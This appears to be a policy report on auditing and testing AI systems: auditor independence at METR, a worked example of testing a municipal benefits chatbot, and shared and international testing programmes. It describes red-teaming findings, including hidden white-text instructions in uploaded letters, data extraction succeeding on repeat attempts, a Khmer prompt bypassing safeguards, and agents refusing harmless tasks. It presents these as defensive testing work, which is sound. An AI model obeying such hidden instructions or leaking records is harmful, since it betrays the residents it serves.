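METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Refusing fees removes the most obvious pressure on an auditor, but an organisation that studies leading models also needs the goodwill of the companies that make them. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that this need had affected its process and some of its judgements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve for any evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its main work.

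Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit.

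METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, which partly answers the concern about its independence. Yet each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 has also agreed that the risk was low. METR may have agreed because the risk really was low or because it was too friendly to Anthropic, and the public evidence is not enough to fully distinguish the two. The criticism about the auditor's authority is harder to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. A law or a contract with a public body could give the auditor rights that the developer cannot withdraw.

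Repeat business creates a milder version of the same problem, since an auditor who hopes to return next year has a reason to be lenient. There are too few qualified auditors to rotate them regularly. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks. At £90,000 a year per person, that would cost only around £48,000, so the main shortage is of people and access. By mid-October 2026 Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

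Public bodies could ease the shortage by dividing the work. Judging whether a test brought out a model's full ability requires an AI specialist, but a statistician can check the sampling, and a security auditor can check who could alter the logs. Any careful reader with the original responses could have found the survey answer that Anthropic miscounted.

Some audits check only whether a company has the right documents. A developer could pass one with a complete set of policies that its engineers ignore. Reading documents can still find weak reasoning with little effort, as METR's October review demonstrated, but the auditor should say that nobody reran the tests. An audit of a claim about a score or a safeguard should always include some new testing.

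*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic objection that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, which would also let other scientists judge the investigators. Her argument is convincing for broad claims about catastrophe, for which no settled methods exist, but it applies much less to a claim such as LG's, which an auditor could check in a few weeks.

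### What a public programme can ask for

A public programme should audit only the claims that affect its decision. The Korean ministry would run its model on its own servers, so it has little need to audit how the developer supervises the developer's internal agents. It needs to know which version it is getting, how the developer tested that version, and whether the safety results apply to the mode it will use. An agency that pays to train a new model also has reason to ask about the developer's internal safeguards.

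The agency can write the following terms into its grant, in addition to its terms on access to the model:

- The developer submits a short list of safety claims, each with the model version, the settings and the supporting evidence. A named executive signs the list and must correct it within ten working days if new evidence contradicts it.
- The agency chooses and pays the auditor, who draws samples from the complete record of test runs and decides which staff to interview.
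- The auditor sees both the internal and public versions of any safety report, and may say publicly if they would leave readers with different impressions.
- The audit report states what the developer removed, why, and whether any conclusion depends on it. A second public body, such as the national AI safety institute, reads the full version.
- The verdict applies only to the version that the auditor examined, and the developer reports any later change to the model or its safeguards.

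The final payment should depend on whether the developer cooperated and corrected its errors. If it depended on a favourable verdict, the developer would have a strong reason to pressure the auditor, and the agency might be reluctant to accept an unfavourable verdict on a project it had chosen. If the grant gives it the right, the agency can still delay the release of the model's weights after an unfavourable verdict.

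A small ministry that buys a finished product has less bargaining power and may have to rely on an audit that someone else commissioned. It can still ask the supplier for the full audit report, with details of its scope, any redactions and the auditor's links with the company. It should check that the audited version and settings match the ones it is buying. If the supplier provides only a certificate or a summary, the ministry should treat the safety claim as unaudited.

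## Testing an application for a public service

An audit of a model covers only part of what a public body buys. An application's instructions, documents, tools and users can also change its answers, so someone has to test the whole product before the public relies on it.

In an invented example, a firm with 20 employees wants to sell a municipality an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The assistant uses a model that another organisation trained. The firm wrote the instructions, connected the model to 300 pages of the municipality's guidance, and added one tool that looks up the progress of a resident's claim and another that reads letters residents upload.

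### Why the model's scores are not enough

The same weakness can do different damage in different products. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a model that makes things up. On its own, the model might invent a historical fact. In a customer service chatbot, it might invent a refund policy, and as an agent it might pay out the wrong refund. A high leaderboard rank does not show that the model will still work well once a firm has added its own data, filters and search.

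Suppose a resident asks a public service's AI assistant how long she has to challenge a decision about her benefit. The assistant searches the guidance, passes the most relevant pages to the model and returns its answer. If the search finds an old page with a three-month limit that no longer applies, even a very capable model will probably repeat it. If the firm that built the assistant has told the model to be brief, the model may leave out an exception that applies to her. Researchers at the Open Data Institute found that models answering questions about British government services became less accurate when told to be more concise.

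Local law also matters, because the correct deadline in one country may be wrong in another. Users' questions also differ from benchmark questions, which are usually complete and correctly spelled. A resident might write "got letter sat not fair what now".

### Harms and thresholds

The firm plans its tests with the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. It advises firms to list the common uses of a product, work out which risks apply to each use, and concentrate on the risks that could do real harm.

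The firm does this with two caseworkers, a municipal lawyer and an adviser from a tenants' group. The caseworkers add a harm that is not one of the five. The assistant might keep chatting with a resident who is about to lose her home and needs help from a person.

IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing and describes two main kinds. A hard gate treats a particular failure as unacceptable, however good the average result is. A comparative threshold judges the application against a reference point such as human performance. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines an overall standard with hard gates. By default, an application must respond safely to 95 per cent of prompts, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation whatever the overall score.

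To find a reference point, the municipality asks two caseworkers to answer 50 old questions without conferring. A third caseworker marks 90 per cent of their answers as correct and complete, so the assistant has to match that rate.

| Harm | Test | Marking | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete advice | 200 questions in English | Model judge; caseworkers check a sample | At least 90% right |
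| Advice that could cost someone money or a home | The same 200 questions | Caseworkers | None |
| Worse advice in other languages | 100 of the questions in Polish and Arabic | Model judge; caseworkers who speak the language | At most 5 points below English |
| Different advice for different groups | 60 pairs of questions that differ in one irrelevant detail | Caseworkers | No clear excess over repeats of an identical question |
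| Leaks of personal data | 150 requests, five times each | Rule | None |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a letter | 60 letters | Rule, then a person | None |
| Failure to hand over | 50 conversations that need a person | Rule | None |

### Questions and marking

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. The municipality collects 1,000 past emails and call notes and removes personal details. The firm chooses 140 real questions from them and writes 60 awkward variants. Some variants contain spelling mistakes or two questions at once. Others leave out a fact the assistant needs, rest on a false assumption, or ask about something outside housing benefit, such as suing a landlord. The tenants' adviser suggests topics that rarely appear in the emails, because some people who need help never write in.

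For each question, caseworkers list the points a correct answer must contain. They also prepare a second set of 200 questions that the firm never sees. At ten minutes each, the 400 questions take about 67 hours, which is probably the municipality's largest cost.

The firm tests a full copy of the product, with the same filters, tools and memory as the live version. The copy contains records of invented residents, so a leak during the test harms nobody. Each record includes a unique nonsense phrase. If that phrase appears in an answer to anyone other than the resident the record describes, the assistant has leaked the record.

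A simple rule can check for these phrases and whether the assistant started a handover. Rules cannot mark free text reliably, so the firm uses a model judge to compare most answers with the caseworkers' lists, and checks the judge's marks against human marks. Caseworkers read every answer about deadlines, eligibility or eviction themselves.

### The first round

The assistant gets 184 of the 200 English questions right, or 92 per cent, which is above the threshold. But in three of its 16 wrong answers, it tells residents they have three months to challenge a decision when they have only one. Anyone who followed that advice could lose the right to challenge, so the assistant fails the hard gate.

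To find the cause, the firm tests the search and the model separately. IMDA compares this kind of assistant to a student in an open-book exam, who can open the wrong chapter or misunderstand the right one. In ten of the 16 cases, the search missed the right page. In the other six, the model had the page and still answered wrongly. All three wrong deadlines came from an old page that the municipality had left online, so a better model would not have helped. The municipality deletes that page and checks the other 299. The New Zealand Government's *Lessons unlocked* reports that its pilot assistant also struggled when the source material was outdated or inconsistent.

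None of the 150 requests for other people's data succeeds on the first attempt, but two succeed on a later attempt. A firm that had tried each request only once would have passed the product. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated applications, from which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data. An application could refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on another.

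The leaks were possible because the model could look up any claim, and only its written instructions prohibited this. The firm changes the software so that the lookup tool returns only the record of the resident who has signed in. This is much safer than a stricter instruction, because the model cannot reveal other residents' records if it cannot retrieve them, however a request is worded.

An attacker could also use the uploaded letters. For example, a dishonest landlord could hide an instruction in a letter to a tenant, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to say that she has no right to benefit. Following IMDA's method, the firm plants such instructions in 60 letters and asks the assistant an ordinary question about each. The assistant follows the hidden instructions in five of them. The firm then strips out invisible text, marks the rest as untrusted and disables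 the claim lookup while the assistant reads a letter.

The assistant also fails to hand over six of the 50 urgent conversations, mostly when the resident mentions the emergency in passing. One resident asks for the name of a form and adds that the bailiffs are coming on Thursday. The firm adds a separate check for urgent messages and an always-visible button for reaching a person. It then tries 20 handovers from start to finish and finds a problem that testing the assistant alone would not have revealed. Three of the handovers, all in the evening, went to a mailbox nobody reads.

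### Unequal quality across languages and groups

On the 100 translated questions, the assistant gets 92 right in English, 90 in Polish and 79 in Arabic. It answers 16 questions correctly in English but not in Arabic, and three in Arabic but not in English. The 95 per cent interval for the 13-point gap between English and Arabic therefore runs from about 5 to 21 points, so Arabic speakers are almost certainly getting worse advice than English speakers.

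Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages. In Singapore's challenge, one participant needed 58 techniques and over an hour to extract data from an application in English, but got it instantly in Khmer with one simple question. That is a single case, but IMDA also reports that the safeguards in a manufacturer's internal chatbot worked in English but failed in Chinese. The firm should repeat the leak and handover tests in every language it offers.

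To test for unequal treatment, the firm asks each question twice, changing one detail that should not matter, such as a name that suggests a different ethnic background. The lawyer has to approve the list of details, because some, such as age or disability, may properly affect a claim. The advice differs in four of 60 pairs. It also differs in three of 60 pairs when the two questions are identical, so the result gives no sign of bias, though a test this small could miss a modest bias.

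Civil-rights groups want official guidance to ask for tests like these. On 31 March 2026, 18 organisations commented on NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks NIST to cover two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means different outputs for people whose cases are otherwise identical, which the firm's paired questions can detect. Disparate impact means worse outcomes for a protected group even when the rule looks neutral. The firm would need results for each group to detect this second form.

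The letter draws on the alliance's test of models that recommended homes to buyers. The alliance concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators define what to measure, because a well-run test can still miss the harms that matter most. People who checked the raw data by hand also found invented content and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. The letter includes no figures from the test, so readers cannot judge how large the problems were.

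The groups also want NIST to recommend stricter standards in fields such as housing, lending and health care, including results by protected group, human oversight and monitoring after launch. Their argument is strong for applications, where a wrong answer affects a particular person's home or income. It applies less well to AI 800-2, because that draft is voluntary guidance on one type of test. Evaluators also have to choose between definitions of fairness. IMDA points out that no system can satisfy all of them at once, so a requirement to "test for bias" gives evaluators little guidance until someone decides which errors matter most.

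NIST does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Its August draft on customised assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what the groups want. In announcing the draft, NIST referred to minimising "negative impacts" but did not mention discrimination. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

### The decision

After the repairs, the municipality runs the second round with its unseen questions and with new letters, requests and conversations.

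| Test | Threshold | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in English | At least 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Seriously wrong advice | None | 3 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Polish below English | At most 5 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| Arabic below English | At most 5 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| Advice changed with an irrelevant detail (with an identical question) | No clear excess | 4 of 60 (3 of 60) | 3 of 60 (3 of 60) |
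| Data leaks | None | 2 of 750 | 0 of 750 |
| Hidden instructions obeyed | None | 5 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Urgent cases not handed over | None | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The firm asks the municipality to accept a 7-point gap for Arabic. The municipality refuses because the only change is that the product missed the target. IMDA allows later changes to a threshold only with a written record and evidence, such as proof that another safeguard has reduced the harm. The assistant therefore launches in English and Polish for three months, and Arabic speakers get a call from an Arabic-speaking adviser.

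Even with no serious errors in 200 answers, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 30 serious errors a month if residents ask 2,000 questions a month. During the trial, caseworkers will read every answer about deadlines or eligibility within one working day and contact anyone who received wrong advice.

Detecting rarer failures takes far larger tests than the Starter Kit suggests. A test would need roughly 92,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, not about 10,000 as the Starter Kit states. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63 per cent.

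If the assistant had failed more badly, the municipality could have given it to caseworkers instead of residents. Caddy, a tool used at the British charity Citizens Advice, supports advisers rather than answering the public directly. It halved response times in a randomised trial, according to the UK government page *Frontline services*.

### What GOV.UK Chat's pilots found

The British government has tested a similar assistant, GOV.UK Chat, on a much larger scale. It answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and staff scored 1,084 answers by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a phone app over four weeks, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the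 assistant's scope.

Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest tests to 90 per cent. The marking was strict, and many of the failed answers were incomplete rather than false. The assistant answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 per cent of all questions within its scope got a fully accurate reply.

Two other results are weaker than they look. The safeguards stopped all 508 recorded attempts to jailbreak the assistant, but the count would miss any attempt that nobody recognised. In the app, 73 per cent of survey respondents found the assistant useful, but only 45 people responded, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

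Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the assistant, which go beyond accuracy to include whether its answers stick to the official guidance and whether it deals properly with questions outside its scope. Outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, tried to get past its safeguards. In the pilots, some people wanted an adviser who could see their personal details, but the assistant could not yet transfer them to one. It would therefore have failed the invented municipality's test.

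The service opened to all users of the app in May 2026. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, then tested it on tax questions. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports accuracy below 90 per cent, though from a much smaller sample. In one case the answer's first line was misleading and the correction came further down, where a hurried reader might miss it. An average across all topics can hide low accuracy on one of them, and the government's account of the pilots gives no accuracy figures for separate topics or groups of users.

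### New models and monitoring in use

Five months after the launch, the firm's model provider announces that it will retire the model. IMDA advises repeating the original tests after any major change, including a new model or new instructions. When the firm repeats them, the replacement gets 95 per cent of the English questions right, one point more than before. But it fails to hand over four of the 50 urgent conversations because it tries to solve the problem itself. The firm keeps the old model until it has fixed this, which it can do only because its contract requires three months' notice of any retirement.

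The judge model can also become unavailable, as the National Fair Housing Alliance warned after its own test. Before switching judges, the firm should have the old and new judges mark the same saved answers. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in the score comes from the assistant or from the judge.

Changes in the law also require a retest. Benefit rates rise each year, which makes some of the caseworkers' model answers wrong. The municipality updates those answers first, because otherwise an assistant that still gives last year's rates would pass. It then runs a smaller set of questions on the topics that changed.

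Between tests, caseworkers read 100 random conversations a month, plus all complaints and any conversations flagged by automatic checks. If 1 per cent of answers are seriously wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and three months of samples have a 95 per cent chance. The municipality compares results by language and adds residents' new questions to its private test set. It also agrees in advance to shut down the claim lookup the same day if a leak is confirmed.

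### What the firm can do by itself

Singapore's free toolkit, Moonshot, is useful for a first check. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists Moonshot's ready-made tests, which include 276 questions about Singapore, 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, and up to 100 prompts on each of several kinds of harmful content. Some tests use a judge model that requires an account with another company, so running them may cost money.

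None of these tests covers housing benefit, and their names can be misleading. Moonshot grades "Data Disclosure" from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The grade comes from 100 general questions about privacy. IMDA notes that these do not directly test for leaks, so an assistant could get an A and still tell a user about a neighbour's claim.

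The firm can do much of the specific work with its own staff and other free software. Inspect can run the firm's 200 questions. KnowOrNot, from Singapore's government technology agency, removes facts from a set of documents one at a time and checks whether the model declines to answer questions that depend on the missing fact. The firm's engineers can also plant the hidden instructions and the nonsense phrases.

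A project testing an application for a public service needs the municipality's caseworkers to decide what counts as a right answer, native speakers to check the translations, and a lawyer to say which differences between residents are lawful. It should also pay an outside security tester, because engineers who built the safeguards tend to try only the attacks they have already thought of. Singapore planned to start accrediting such testers by the third quarter of 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

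A Singapore pilot illustrates what outside testers can add. AI Verify Foundation (2025) matched 17 organisations that used AI applications with 16 testing firms. One application was CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. The British firm Advai first ran public benchmarks to get a quick impression, then used 386 prompts that people had written for the test, which included tricks such as doctored content and subtle imitations of scams. IMDA reports that these tailored tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

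## Sharing test services among small firms, public bodies and countries

The firm with the housing-benefit assistant needed caseworkers, native speakers, a lawyer and a security tester for a single product. Many small organisations cannot afford all of these. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition, points out in a brief on developing countries that independent checks of AI take time, infrastructure and specialised skills that are often scarce. Organisations can share some of these resources, but each has to provide the rest itself.

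### What sharing makes cheaper

If N organisations share a service, the average cost to each is:

average cost = F/N + c

F is the fixed cost, which stays the same however many organisations use the service, and c is the cost of each organisation's own test. Suppose F is £90,000 a year for an engineer to maintain the test platform, and c is £8,000 for the questions, marking and computing needed to test one organisation's product.

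| Organisations | Share of the platform | Own test | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £90,000 | £8,000 | £98,000 |
| 10 | £9,000 | £8,000 | £17,000 |
| 30 | £3,000 | £8,000 | £11,000 |
| 100 | £900 | £8,000 | £8,900 |

Sharing the platform with nine partners saves the original user £81,000 a year. Growing from 30 users to 100 saves each existing user only £2,100 a year, so once the platform has 30 users, its managers should concentrate on making each test cheaper.

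Test data can also be shared. The municipality's caseworkers spent about 67 hours on 400 questions. Ten municipalities under the same national rules could divide that work and spend less than seven hours each. Experts can be shared as well. A small firm may need a statistician for only four days a year, and a shared service can hire one full-time, but someone still has to pay for the four days of work on that firm's product.

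The cost of testing the application itself is the hardest to share. Ten municipalities with ten different assistants have ten search systems and ten sets of access rules to test. Even if they all bought the same assistant, each would have to check its own handovers to staff. In the earlier example, no shared test would have found that some urgent cases went to a mailbox that nobody read in the evening.

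### Four arrangements

Some governments publish free test software. In the United States, NIST has begun testing models on other organisations' secret data under the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. The EU subsidises test sites for AI products, and Singapore matches organisations that use AI with firms that test it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may use it | What the user receives | Who sees the results |
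|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open tools | Governments pay for development; users pay for staff and computing | Anyone | Software and ready-made tests | The user |
| Secret-data testing (AITE) | NIST runs the tests and lists no fee | Anyone who accepts the rules, as capacity allows | Scores on data that developers cannot train on | The public |
| Subsidised facilities (EU) | The EU, member states and sometimes the user | Technology providers; discounts mainly for small European firms | Tests in realistic settings and expert help | Probably the user and the facility, depending on their contract |
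| Brokered testing (Singapore) | The user, if the tester charges | Organisations with a product in use or close to it | Guidance, an introduction and a test | The user and the tester |

Open tools such as Inspect and Moonshot have the simplest economics, because they cost their makers about the same whether ten people or ten thousand download them, and users don't have to queue. AISI keeps adding to its free collection, most recently with Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test. But free software is most useful to organisations that already have engineers, and it gives a buyer no assurance that a supplier ran the test properly.

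### Testing on secret data

NIST launched AITE in July 2026, partly to avoid contamination. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that others cannot access, and learns how well leading models perform the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. A water company could, for instance, submit unpublished photographs of damaged pipes and find out which models can recognise a crack, without having to build its own test platform.

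The programme began with three tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*. In all three, the model receives text and an image and answers in text. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny devices that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events, and its scoring weighs missed events against false alarms. NIST chose basic tasks in each field and plans to add harder ones as models improve.

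NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases. In the first, it accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. The second adds more kinds of task, the third greatly increases the number of tests and models, and the fourth continues that growth as needs change. NIST has given no dates because the pace depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated service.

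According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, data and models both receive the protection the US government gives to sensitive but unclassified information. The results are public, and NIST names the organisation that submitted each model. Some of NIST's older evaluations let participants remain anonymous. Naming participants is better for buyers, but it may discourage small developers that expect poor scores from taking part, which would make the field look stronger in the published results than it is.

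### The EU's test facilities

The EU has four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for farming and food, health, manufacturing, and cities. Each has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and together they have more than €220 million from the EU and its member states, according to the European Commission. They accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, roughly from a working prototype to a finished system. For example, a company could test a weeding robot in a real field, which no benchmark can replace.

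Each facility is a network of sites. TEF-Health, for example, has 52 partners in nine countries. A firm picks a service and confirms that it is eligible before buying. LNE, the French testing laboratory that coordinates the French partners in three of the facilities, says the subsidy is a discount on the price. To get it, a firm must be a privately owned, profit-making start-up or small company in the EU with a suitable prototype. A municipality that built its own assistant would therefore have to pay full price or find other funding. The size of the discount seems to vary, since AI-MATTERS's *TEF* (2025) offered small firms free access to the manufacturing facility.

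The European Commission reports that staff at the facilities and at the EU's digital innovation hubs, which advise firms at an earlier stage, consider it a central challenge to judge when a company is mature enough for full testing. A firm that comes too early may use a costly field trial to find faults that a free benchmark would have shown. The hubs could run that benchmark first and refer only the firms that pass to the facilities.

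The EU also plans a facility for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a summary of the forthcoming call by the consultancy Tiko Pro, gives a budget of about €10 million for two to three years, with sites in at least three countries and applications due in the second quarter of 2027. The budget is less than a fifth of the average for the four existing facilities. It would come to €20,000 per firm if the facility served 500 firms and €200,000 if it served 50.

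Public bodies could share test facilities. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities check AI products that are already on sale, and few could afford their own laboratory. In 2024 the Commission invited bids for a pilot of a shared facility that would develop test procedures, train the authorities' staff and give independent advice, according to Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*. The budget of €1.5 million, or about €56,000 for each of the 27 member states, might pay for designing the facility and some training, but not for regular testing.

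### Singapore's brokered tests

Singapore chose to match organisations with testing firms rather than build a test site. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox opened on 7 July 2025, after a pilot that spring, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA run it. An organisation applies with a product, and the foundation assesses the application and suggests testing firms. The organisation and the testing firm agree terms, carry out the test on their own systems and write a case study within three months.

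The introduction to a tester is free, but the tester may charge. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the organisers were working towards paying part of the fee, with testing in Singapore as one of the conditions. The user and the tester keep the results private unless they agree otherwise. The public case study covers the risks, methods, difficulties and effort, but not the scores. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses. Testing does not lead to certification of the product.

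These terms make it easier for a company to admit that its product has problems. They also make the scheme less useful to a buyer, who can learn how a supplier tested its chatbot but not whether the chatbot did well.

Applicants must also teach the organisers something new, for example about an industry or a type of risk that earlier tests did not cover. This requirement is reasonable for a scheme meant to inform future standards, but it could exclude the tenth small firm with an ordinary customer service chatbot, which may need help as much as the first did.

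Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, one of the participants, told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests and computing numbers was easier than knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results. If other users have the same experience, an introduction to a good tester may help a small firm more than free computing. The foundation says it has since launched its accreditation programme and named a first group of testing firms, which had to show technical competence, readiness to operate and sound finances.

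### Evidence of use

Singapore has published the clearest count of participants. Its pilot tested applications from 17 organisations between March and May 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that about half of the 33 users and testers were based in Singapore and that almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with people overseeing them. The pilot shows that brokered testing can work quickly for organisations that already have a product running, but it is weaker evidence for those still deciding whether to launch one.

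The European figures mostly count the services on offer rather than the firms that use them. In a press release carried by Ritzau, the coordinator of AI-MATTERS said the facility had about 290 services for small manufacturers. The Commission's overview of the four facilities, updated in September 2026, gives their budgets but not the number of firms served, so readers cannot work out the cost per firm from it. A €50 million facility would have cost €10,000 per firm if it had helped 5,000 firms, but €100,000 if it had helped 500. An analysis of 26 experiments at CitCom.ai, the facility for cities, confirms that firms use it but does not give a total. Most of the services in those experiments were ordinary testing, and help with regulatory trials was the least popular.

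AITE is too new to judge. NIST so far lists three tests and one example model, an open one from autumn 2025.

None of these programmes appears to publish waiting times or the share of users who changed a product after testing. Both would be easy to collect. A service could record the dates of each application and report, then ask users three months later what they had changed. Suppose 60 firms finish a test, 35 repair a fault and five cancel a launch. Those 40 decisions would be better evidence of the service's value than a list of 290 things it can do. The service should also record how many users were testing a product for the first time, because a subsidy achieves little if it pays for tests that firms would have bought anyway.

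### Joint tests between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has published three joint testing exercises, all meant mainly to improve methods. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores they obtained.

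| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading, with some unanswerable questions) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes shared their code and transcripts to find out why their mathematics scores differed. They traced the difference to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software extracted the final number from them. After debugging, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. On the reading test, neither team had made a mistake, but the American score was 9.4 points above the British one because the American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent more time improving the instructions it gave the model. Rival models often differ by less than 9.4 points.

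The second exercise, in early 2025, tested model safety in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Chinese, and native speakers marked the answers.

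On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and their weakest results were on jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

The model judge was unreliable in some languages. Its verdicts differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones. In Japan's detailed figures, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of risky prompts unacceptable, while the judge flagged only 41 of those 81 and no others. An institute without Japanese speakers would have reported a rate of 10 per cent instead of 20. The judge often passed answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

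Human annotators also disagreed with one another. The French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright controls, but only the French annotator thought they were detailed enough to act on. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, the Chinese annotator counted it as a successful attack and the English annotator did not. Canada found that one question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything harmful, because the poem's copyright had expired there. A shared test therefore needs a shared marking guide and someone in each country with the authority to remove a question that makes no sense under local law.

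Sharing also left each country with a lot of work. A full set of 699 prompts for two models produces 1,398 answers. Marking them at two minutes each would take one person about 47 hours. The exercise had only one annotator for Telugu.

### Testing agents together

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money moved in fraudulent payments.

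The better model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These rates measure more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to finish it. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Translation also caused some failures. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent had to look for someone who was not listed.

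Two model judges disagreed with people more often than the judge in the earlier language exercise had, by 15 to 36 per cent for one and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. They were usually too lenient. Agents' behaviour is harder to mark than a single answer, but part of the rise in disagreement may also come from a better method. Annotators in the earlier exercise could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have influenced them to agree with it. This time, the organisers kept the verdicts off the main marking sheet.

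The UK led the hacking part of the third joint testing exercise, testing two open models with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office's role. The testers varied the prompts, the tools, the token limit and the randomness of the models' answers, but the choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any of these. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off, so a small institute could have halved its computing by stopping there. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, but AISI's 2026 tests showed newer models making good use of much larger budgets.

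### Who controls a shared test

Contributing to a joint test does not give a country the ability to run its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles of all ten network members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Australia ran models in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran them in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three.

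Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the language exercise it marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, and in the agent exercise it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. The model judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya was well placed to notice their errors but had little control over the judges themselves. Adan and colleagues worked from public documents, which cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative. Canada's position suggests that national wealth does not fully explain how the roles were divided.

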